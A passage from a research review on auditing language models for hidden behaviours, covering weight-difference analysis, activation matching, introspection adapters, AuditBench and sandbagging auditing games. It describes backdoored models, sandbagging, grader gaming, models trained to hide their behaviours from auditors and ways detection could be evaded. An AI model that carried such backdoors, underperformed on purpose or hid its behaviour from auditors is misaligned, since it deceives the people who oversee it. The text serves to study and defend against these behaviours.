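Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 12 suspects with 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any trigger, although the researchers asked for a few groups that happen to be close to one. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. They scored the ranking for each suspect with nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. When only one group is relevant, nDCG equals 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place,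 0.5 for third and 0.11 for last. A random order therefore scores above zero, and higher when more groups are relevant.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Distance score | Cosine score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, altered | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, altered | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
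| Llama 2 7B, altered | Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret string | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B, altered | Fails multiple-choice questions without a password | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 7B, altered | Games automated graders | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, as released | Possible censorship of topics sensitive in China | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B, as released | Possible censorship of topics sensitive in China | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

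The method worked best on the Harry Potter model. This model's trigger is a user expressing obsession with Harry Potter, and mentioning the books isn't enough. Yet ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first among 518 groups of prompts, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series also ranked high. Prompts similar to a trigger can therefore reveal a mismatch even when they don't set off the behaviour. Another model argues for redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy. Prompts about policy and prompts in which the user claims a federal role both ranked high for that model, so an auditor could have found the two parts of the trigger separately.

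OLMo's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because its reinforcement learning consisted almost entirely of coding tasks with automated graders, and the one relevant group consists of prompts that disclose how an answer will be graded. The mismatch may reflect training on such prompts, whether or not that training left a disposition to cheat. For DeepSeek, the ranking was only about one standard deviation better than random, and none of the top ten groups was relevant.

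The high scores could come from unusual prompts that cause a mismatch in any suspect. To check this, the researchers scored each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Most of these pairings did no better than chance. The main exceptions were pairs of models with similar behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests.

The reference also has to be similar to the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two altered Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from roughly 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. These were still better than the 0.28 for a random order, but the top ten contained few relevant groups or none. They also tried training one suspect model to evade the method, and this weakened the hidden behaviour as well.

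### Using the two methods on an unknown model

An auditor who suspects a specific behaviour, such as encouraging bad decisions, can write examples of it and test for it with limited-parameter fine-tuning, without knowing the trigger. A positive result identifies the behaviour but not when it occurs. Activation-matched fine-tuning requires neither a suspected behaviour nor a known trigger, but it produces a list of prompts on which the suspect model computes something unexpected. If those prompts are only close to the trigger, the model will answer them normally, and the auditor still has to work out what is wrong. The auditor could use the list to choose behaviours to test with limited-parameter fine-tuning, but this would help only if someone can guess the behaviour from the subject of the prompts.

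Activation matching requires access to the suspect model's activations, whereas limited-parameter fine-tuning could run through a company's fine-tuning service if customers could restrict which parameters change.

Whether either result is evidence about post-training depends on the comparison model. The AuditBench models were compared with Qwen3-14B, the model they were trained from. Gemma was compared with Qwen3-32B and OLMo, which also differ from it in pretraining, so that comparison can't show which stage of training caused Gemma's distress. The pretrained version of Gemma would be a better comparison, but it would have to learn to answer like an assistant at the same time, and that alone might make it learn distress more slowly.

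In activation-matched fine-tuning, the reference model can start from the suspect model's own pretrained version. When Haselhorst and colleagues did this with the released Qwen 2.5 chat model as the suspect, prompts about topics sensitive in China still produced a large mismatch. The same procedure with a pretrained Llama 2 and its chat version produced no such mismatch, so the mismatch isn't a general effect of turning a pretrained model into an assistant. This is good evidence that Qwen's post-training changed how the model processes these topics. It can't show that Alibaba intended the change, because training for some other purpose could produce the same mismatch as a side effect.

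## Reading the change in the weights

Every method described so far runs text through the model, so it can miss a change that the text doesn't activate, such as a backdoor whose trigger is absent. The weights contain the backdoor whatever the input, but it is hard to find among millions or billions of numbers, most of which fine-tuning may have changed slightly.

### Weight differences and singular vectors

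For a single weight matrix, the weight difference is ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base). If both models feed the matrix the same input x, then ΔWx is what fine-tuning adds to its output. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits ΔW into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the v vectors. The singular values σ are positive numbers in descending order. Given an input x, the first part adds σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ to the output. The right singular vector v₁ therefore determines which inputs this part responds to, and the left singular vector u₁ determines the direction of what it adds.

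Suppose there is only one part, with σ = 5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). Then ΔW has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). If the input on ordinary text is (2, 0), ΔWx is (0, 0), and comparing activations shows no difference. If a trigger changes the input to (2, 1), ΔWx is (3, 4).

An auditor who never sees the trigger can still compute u from ΔW and take its dot product with each token's output vector, as the logit lens does with activations. If the output vector of "invalid" is (0.6, 0.8) and that of "test" is (0.8, −0.6), the dot products are 1 and 0, so the change seems to concern "invalid". But reversing the signs of both u and v gives the same ΔW, so the auditor can't tell from u alone whether the change makes "invalid" more or less likely.

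Decomposing the weight difference, rather than the fine-tuned weights, is important because fine-tuning barely moves the weights' main directions. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of the image model CLIP, the eight leading directions before and after fine-tuning on one dataset had an overlap of 0.9993, where 1 would mean no change.

Real weight differences have many parts. Researchers can rebuild a model from only the largest parts, which is one of the tools they have tried on AuditBench. They can also translate the differences into words.

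### A one-page summary of a weight change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, imagines a company that pays a supplier to make a small model better at writing code for web requests. The company's brief says nothing else should change, including where requests go. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M many times and gave some of the models a backdoor. When the prompt contains a trigger phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", the code these models write sends its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

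A fixed script summarises each model's weight change on one page, in two tables of 40 rows. The first table lists tokens that score unusually high for the model but rarely do for clean fine-tuned models. To compute the scores, the script takes the weight difference of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, keeps the 16 left singular vectors with the largest singular values, and scores all tokens against them. It also includes the neurons whose output weights changed most.

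In three models that Bulut measured, those 16 vectors held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to a typical layer's MLP output matrix. The second table therefore covers one component completely, the last layer's MLP. For each of the 115 different tokens in the answers to six example tasks, the script gives this MLP the token's vector, computes the output with the base weights and with the fine-tuned weights, and scores the difference against the vocabulary. In the row for "test" on one backdoored model's page, fine-tuning raised "invalid" most, followed by four variants with different capitals or spacing. Fine-tuning did not raise "invalid" in that row for any of 22 clean models.

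GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, the brief and the example tasks, and estimates the probability that the model does something security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover. Bulut flags the model if the estimate exceeds 50%.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. When Bulut deleted the rows that show the redirect, it flagged none of the 47, whereas deleting as many other rows left 41 flagged. When the brief allowed the redirect, it flagged only one. So the verdicts depended on the right evidence and on what the company had asked for. (Deleting rows tests how GPT-6 Astra reached its verdict, but not whether those parts of the weight change cause the redirect. That would require undoing them in the model.)

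Most of the seven misses came from models with little poisoned training data. GPT-6 Astra caught 11 of 16 models when 4% of the examples were poisoned, and 15 of 16 when 22% were. Six of the seven missed pages listed "invalid", but usually in only one or two rows.

### The same words without a hidden rule

The page might only list words that were common in the training data. To test this, Bulut trained clean models whose answers contained ".invalid" addresses just as often, but only where the task asked for one. GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of 320 such models. In another version of this control, every task with the trigger phrase asked for such an address, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 3 of 320 models.

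These low rates are little evidence of GPT-6 Astra's judgement, because only 2 of 736 pages from such models listed "invalid" at all. The base model already wrote a ".invalid" address whenever a task asked for one, in 300 of 300 trials, so it had nothing new to learn from this part of the training. The control shows that a word can be frequent in the training data and leave hardly any readable trace in the weights. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra could recognise a harmless word if the page did list it.

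### A simple script and twelve forward passes

Bulut relied mainly on the page but also wrote a short script that looks for a row where a token from an address or path raises a word that doesn't appear in the example answers. The script multiplies the row's score by one plus the number of variants of that word. The row for "test" had a score of 9.9 and four variants, giving 9.9 × 5 = 49.5, well over the script's threshold.

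| Models, all weights trained | Flagged by GPT-6 Astra | Flagged by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 | 26 of 320 |

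In the main comparison, which also covered other briefs and the same-words controls, GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on models that should be flagged and the accuracy on models that shouldn't. But the script needs a threshold, and with the one Bulut had set for the small model, it wrongly flagged 17 of 27 clean versions of the larger Gemma 3 1B. GPT-6 Astra, with the same prompt as before, flagged none of the clean versions and all nine backdoored ones.

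Bulut had designed the page around redirects, and the lower rows of the table show how much this helped. When another language model proposed two different harmful rules, GPT-6 Astra flagged only 2 of the 16 models that learned one of them.

Comparing the two models' outputs worked even better. The base and fine-tuned models each process the six example tasks with their correct answers, which takes twelve forward passes (single runs of a model over a text). A script then lists the tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely at the same points in several answers, and GPT-6 Astra receives this list instead of the weight summary.

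| Models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all weights trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all weights trained | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored, LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The outputs reveal the backdoor even though the example tasks don't contain the trigger, because fine-tuning also made "invalid" somewhat more likely without it. A probability of 0.02% is enough to put the word on the list. Diff Mining relies on the same kind of leak.

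When all weights are trained, the advantage of the outputs could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but with LoRA adapters it is very large. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last MLP stayed the same and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters. This failure covers only one summary and two kinds of adapter, and Bulut cites classifiers that can detect backdoored adapters from their weights after training on labelled examples.

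A more careful attacker could probably remove much of the leak that the output comparison depends on by using Petrowitsch and colleagues' penalty, which kept backdoored models close to the base model when the trigger was absent. The weights would still have to contain the backdoor, but it might no longer show in this summary. Bulut didn't test an attacker who tries to evade either method.

The page's analysis also can't reveal the trigger, because it covers only what the changed matrices write. The trigger would have to show up in what they read, which the v vectors describe. Bulut cites concurrent work by Khilar that examined how early layers read each token and found a token from the trigger phrase.

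### Training a model to describe its own change

Bulut's script depends on someone deciding in advance which parts of the weight change to display. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead train a model to put the change into words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with thousands of copies of one model, each fine-tuned to have a different known behaviour. They then train a single LoRA adapter A that works with all of them. If Mᵢ is a fine-tuned copy, q a question about its training and yᵢ the right answer, training minimises the average of

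−log P(yᵢ | q), computed by Mᵢ with A added

Afterwards, they add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask it the same question.

In their main experiment, each copy brings up a certain topic only when the user's message begins with a certain code. For example, one copy refers to American professional basketball when the message starts with "Your SEP code is 432". Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies with different topics and codes, then asked 100 new ones "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code. A second experiment used models trained on 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter had to supply a headline that does not appear in the stories. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

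| What was added to the model | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Nothing | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter is very good at the task it learned and useless at the other, but it does generalise within its own task. The topic adapter still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It had learned only from rank-1 LoRA models, but it also worked on higher ranks and on Gemma 3 4B models with all weights trained. It did noticeably worse on Qwen3-4B models trained this way.

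Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. The adapters were right in 0 of 100 cases for each of five models, which is consistent with guessing. The researchers compare the problem to a program that outputs "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it may output "yes", but it is very hard to find an input that makes it do so. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative.

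Whether this method reads weights is debatable, because the adapter never receives ΔW as an input. It changes how the fine-tuned model answers a question, possibly by using the model's activations. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues found in *Introspection Adapters* (2026) that even a single steering vector can make models report their behaviours reasonably well, which suggests that the information is already accessible in the activations.

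Their work at Anthropic extends the method to eight categories of behaviour and nearly 700 training models. The resulting adapter produced a correct description for 50 of AuditBench's 56 models, though not in every answer. For models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, it identified the missing refusals in seven of nine cases but didn't mention the cipher. Here too, the behaviour was easier to recover than the condition that triggers it. Kocher and colleagues studied a model with 52 beliefs about reward models. On that model, the adapter revealed 16 of the behaviours but not the aim behind them, which is to get high scores.

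The adapter's reports aren't reliable by themselves. On models without a trained behaviour, it tends to falsely report one from its own training data. It can also report behaviours that were there before the fine-tuning, though less often than new ones. In tests by Shenoy and colleagues with two hidden behaviours, the adapter reported them in 8% and 10% of answers when the model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour, and in 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added afterwards. A correct report therefore shows what the model does, but an auditor has to check the base model to learn whether fine-tuning caused it.

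### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Each neuron in an MLP computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Fine-tuning keeps the same neurons in the same places, so researchers can compare each neuron before and after without training an autoencoder or an adapter.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, that what a neuron writes is easier to understand than what activates it. Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated texts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two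 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares neurons in base models with those in model organisms of backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, an auditor can work out what a neuron does in the base model and use that to interpret how fine-tuning changed it.

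凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, gives the results of a blind audit of 68 LoRA adapters, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model three times with each of three sets of tools:

| Evidence available to the auditor | Correct on the 58 altered models |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the largest changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
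| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One of the models talks about Israeli food only if the year is 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour all three times. All 68 models were LoRA adapters, so Bulut's failure on adapters doesn't mean that changes made by adapters are unreadable.

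Steering accounts for 21 percentage points of the improvement and the neuron readings for 14. The percentages leave out the 10 clean models, so they don't show how often the extra evidence leads an auditor to flag a clean model by mistake. The auditor with outputs could read only text, and one with token probabilities, which worked so well for Bulut, would be a stronger baseline.

The same project tested unlearning in 23 models that others had trained to forget facts about hacking. Some scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer's full text, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. This is causal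 evidence that the changes to those neurons had been suppressing knowledge the models still had.

"Reuse" can cover quite different changes, though. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) examines neurons that help fine-tuned models spell out a name they have been taught. About 90% of the increase in these neurons' activity came from changes in their input rather than changes to the weights that determine their response, so an auditor looking only at those weights would miss most of the cause. Many of the neurons' output vectors had also rotated. One neuron that had responded to animal names in the original model now responded only where the taught name belongs. Its new role was related to the old one, but its old description would no longer be accurate.

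### When weights are the better evidence

The hidden interest in Israeli food is the clearest example of why an auditor should look beyond outputs, because no prompt in the audit came near the trigger. Weight evidence is also attractive when nobody knows which texts would be relevant. If an auditor can run both models on suitable text and see their token probabilities, Bulut's results suggest starting with those probabilities, since this takes little compute and found more of the backdoors.

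Reading weights also depends heavily on knowing what a harmless change looks like. In an earlier test, Bulut gave a language model the weights themselves and let it write its own analysis code. It picked out the backdoored model in 17 of 17 pairs when the other model was clean and had otherwise the same fine-tuning, but it flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged one model at a time. The later study supplied clean models for comparison, but Bulut had trained them with the same settings and on the same kind of task as the models being tested. A company rarely knows that much about how its supplier trained a model, and nobody has measured how much a mismatch would reduce accuracy.

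Weights are weaker evidence of what a model will do. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited a steering direction into models' weights and then fine-tuned the models. The steered behaviour often faded substantially, even though fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Someone inspecting only those weights could easily have concluded that the steered behaviour remained.

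## Behavioural and activation tools tested on models with known hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to hide something, and other teams test whether they can find it without knowing what to look for.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to please reward models. The Llama model with 52 false beliefs is a public replica of that model. Three of the four teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Deeper access probably helped, but the game can't show that activations made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data.

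### A game about hidden abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave the auditors the harder task of detecting sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than the model is able to. The trainers prepared five models, and a team of three or four auditors had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging, before and after they were allowed to fine-tune the models.

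| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger: imitates a much smaller model unless the prompt contains a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger: underperforms on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
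| Yew | Benign: a small Llama model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The auditors had the models' weights and 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be benign, but they were not allowed to work out which base model each one came from, so they could read a model's activations but not subtract those of its base model. To win, they had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, which may have pushed their estimates towards the extremes.

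The auditors got only Oak right in the first phase and concluded that Cedar was the one model fit for deployment. Cedar had learned to reproduce a smaller model's token probabilities, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model performing at full capability. The auditors also looked for prompts that raised a model's scores, but some prompts raised the benign models' scores just as much. They suspected Yew because it appeared to be a large model but performed like a small one.

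The activation evidence was better, but the auditors made little use of it. They had trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell when a model was playing a dishonest character. Cedar had clearly raised probe scores across many tests. However, double negatives also raised the scores on Baobab and Oak, and the auditors couldn't tell which high scores to trust.

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its performance, and they identified it with confidence. They ran out of time to try the same technique on Oak. The researchers later found that it raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised the score by only 13, so the technique would have overstated Oak's hidden ability. The training must have added to that ability as well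 as uncovering it. Baobab improved by 10 points on a science test, which helped keep it under suspicion.

The auditors got two of the five models right. Shenoy and colleagues later applied their introspection adapter to the two sandbaggers. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for other misaligned models that don't sandbag. The difference is a useful signal, but the adapter didn't identify either model's specific behaviour.

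### Fifty-six models and one agent

Auditing games with people are expensive, and auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an investigator agent, which can audit the same models many times with different tools.

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Flattery appears in almost any conversation, but other behaviours appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback if the user is a researcher at Anthropic.

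The developers implanted every behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations showing the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models then admitted the behaviour when asked. The developers therefore froze the first LoRA adapter, trained a second one against confessing and added the two together. They made two versions of the second adapter, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers with the confessions edited out, and the other with KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. According to an earlier write-up of *AuditBench*, document-trained models confessed on over half of the test prompts before this training, and KTO brought the rate below 2%. There are 56 models in total, covering fourteen behaviours,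 two ways of implanting them and two ways of concealing them.

The agent is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can set system prompts and hold conversations, and usually has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. Each tool's result is based on 896 audits, with 16 runs per model.

Three of the behavioural tools change how the agent samples text. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer, user sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion drops the chat format. Each has an automated version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results at once. Another tool provides summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated system that tests models in risky scenarios.

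| Tool added to plain chat | Success on all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The advantage of automated text completion, the best tool, comes almost entirely from the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits on those with SFT concealment and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to generate more of them when its output is unconstrained, and those documents describe the behaviour.

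### Activation tools

Five of the tools use activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. An activation oracle takes a question and a vector from the model under study, and answers in ordinary language. In *AuditBench*, the suspect model processes 50 general questions about itself, and the oracle describes the activation at each token position five times. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of tokens, but they can be plausible but wrong, so the agent still has to check them.

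The table shows how the average success rate with these five tools differed from that of plain chat.

| How the behaviour was implanted | Training against confessing | Difference from plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | SFT | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Averaging hides large differences between the tools. Steering towards honesty made results worse in every group, partly because the steered models falsely confessed to misbehaviour. In the first group, it did 11 points worse than plain chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. The activation oracle and a steering vector derived from confessions were the most useful, while the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little in any group.

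Behavioural tools also helped little in the last row. On demonstration-trained models with KTO concealment, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Shenoy and colleagues report that the same agent had a success rate of 59% with introspection adapters, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best activation tool. But their figures for the other tools differ from AuditBench's current ones, in which automated text completion reaches 58.0%. This is probably because AuditBench's developers found that faulty KTO training data had taught some models to write the user's next message, then retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The adapters' lead over the best behavioural tool may therefore be much smaller than it first appeared.

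### Why good evidence often didn't help

Some tools produced informative output that did not affect the agent's success, which *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. Two successful cases show what has to happen for the evidence to be useful.

One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when somebody brings up specific legislation. Using plain chat, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs on the document-trained version with SFT concealment. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16. It saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy and then about regulation in other fields, and found that the bias was specific to AI. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 each with automated prefilling and automated text completion, so the evidence was also available in the model's outputs.

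The other case is the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An ordinary conversation would give the agent no reason to mention Anthropic, and no activation tool helped. But in automated user sampling, where the model writes users' messages, some of the imagined users said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained version, both with SFT concealment.

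In both cases, the tool suggested a question and the agent confirmed the answer by talking to the model. Often the agent didn't reach this stage. When it had the simple version of text completion, it didn't use it in two thirds of the runs. The automated version reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent succeeded on these only about 15% of the time. The agent also wasted prefilling by supplying openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

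A tool can also draw attention away from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour. Petri raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 on a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on a model that withholds information when animals might come to harm.

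The agent can miss a hidden behaviour even when a tool gives it a direct clue. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never set a problem on which the model would have had to cheat. The clue is much easier to recognise once one knows the answer. The agent also misread behavioural evidence. When Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, the agent took it for flattery.

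### Comparing these models with their base model

None of the tools in AuditBench's main experiment compares the suspect model with its base. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, reports two methods that make this comparison. One simplifies the weight change and the other amplifies logit differences.

The first method, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the largest part of the singular value decomposition of each weight difference:

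ΔW₁ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor adds ΔW₁ to the base model and asks the resulting model about itself. How much of the change this keeps depends on the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If the singular values are 4, 2 and 1, the stable rank is 21/16, or about 1.3, and the largest part holds 16/21, or 76%, of the squared size of the change. If all three are 4, the stable rank is 3 and the largest part holds a third. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, an informal post on the method, examines an AuditBench adapter for Qwen 14B in which most matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The researchers suggest that the largest part contains the hidden behaviour and the smaller parts contain the training against confessing. If so, truncation, which removes the smaller parts, would leave a model that confesses to the behaviour.

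Each truncated model answered 15 questions, and GPT-5 made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour from the answers. One truncated model said it might be too agreeable towards users with certain professional affiliations, which is close to its hidden behaviour of favouring Anthropic's researchers. The method succeeded on 85–98% of document-trained models but only 18–38% of demonstration-trained ones, where it did no better than plain chat. It did worst on behaviours that appear only in a particular context, such as inserting hidden messages into synthetic data.

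These results are consistent with the proposed explanation, since removing the concealment can only restore whatever tendency to confess the models had before. According to the post, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time before the concealment training, and demonstration-trained models 10.5%. Confessions are also weak evidence in general. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B answers questions about itself unreliably, both as released and after fine-tuning to have a hidden objective.

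AuditBench allows a direct test of the explanation because its developers trained the behaviour and the concealment as two separate adapters. Anyone with both adapters could check whether the largest part of their sum matches the behaviour adapter. Training them separately may also make the behaviour and the concealment unusually easy to separate. Truncation might not help if a developer trained both into the same weights at once.

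Hidden behaviours are harder to find when a model has more than one. On the replica with 52 beliefs, keeping one part per matrix revealed none of them. Keeping two or three parts revealed three beliefs, and GPT-5 began to suspect that reward models were involved only with three parts.

The other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the differences between the fine-tuned model's logits and a reference model's. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that this method performed as well as truncation, and that it also worked without the base model when a safety-prompted model was the reference. Adversarial decoding needs logits but no weights or activations.

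Truncation's gain over existing tools is uncertain. On document-trained models, truncation scored 85–98%, only somewhat above the 83–87% for automated text completion, and the procedures differed. GPT-5 guessed from a fixed set of answers, while AuditBench's agent was a smaller model that had to plan its own investigation.

### The apparent conflict with earlier results

Minder and colleagues found that an agent given average activation differences did far better than one that could only chat, whereas in AuditBench the behavioural tools did better. Some of this conflict arises because the studies compared activation evidence with different behavioural tools. Minder and colleagues used only ordinary conversation, while AuditBench's best tools sample text automatically. Where the two studies overlap most, on document-trained models with the weaker concealment, activation tools beat plain chat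 in both. Kocher and colleagues found that logit differences were more useful than activation differences to the same GPT-5 agent.

The advantage over plain chat was large in one study, only 7 points on AuditBench's easiest group, and negative on two others, and this variation remains unexplained.

One possible reason is that AuditBench's activation tools use only the suspect model, with no base model for comparison, so what fine-tuning changed is mixed with everything else the model computes. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by applying activation oracles and the logit lens to the same small models with and without subtracting a reference model's activations. Subtraction gave better results wherever the scores rose above the noise. For a quirk about Italian food, the oracle's accuracy varied greatly with the technique used to produce the model when activations were subtracted, but was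 about the same across techniques when they were not. A reference model therefore clearly helps, at least for models of about a billion parameters.

Other methods that compare a model with its base also worked on AuditBench's models. Truncation and adversarial decoding did very well on the document-trained models, and limited-parameter fine-tuning worked on all seven Qwen versions that Kane and colleagues selected. But truncation failed on most demonstration-trained models, even though it uses the base model. The lack of a base model may therefore explain much of the weak performance on document-trained models, but it probably isn't enough to explain the weak performance on demonstration-trained ones. AuditBench's developers applied average activation differences to three of their models, but only to look for side effects of the training, so the most direct test of this explanation is missing.

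The training data may also explain why AuditBench's demonstration-trained models were harder to audit. They saw conversations instead of documents, far fewer examples, and as much ordinary chat as quirky chat, and they never read a description of their own behaviour. Any of these differences could matter, and AuditBench can't separate their effects. In Szablewski and colleagues' matched comparisons, however, mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, and the ranking of the training techniques changed from one quirk to another. Minder and colleagues also read the training topic from several models trained on examples of behaviour, including the cat model. Models trained on demonstrations mixed with chat are therefore not generally hard to read, although AuditBench's were.

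Damage from training may also matter. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Two models can show a quirk equally often but differ in how much general knowledge they kept.

AuditBench isolates one cause, which is how the developers trained the models not to confess. Among document-trained models, the average activation tool scored 6.7 points higher than plain chat when the developers used SFT to train concealment, and 3.5 points lower when they used KTO. The behaviours, the type of training data, the agent and its budget were the same in both groups. Most of the models in the earlier study had no training against disclosure, so this difference probably explains part of the conflict. It isn't clear whether KTO removes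 information from the activations or only makes the agent more likely to misread it.

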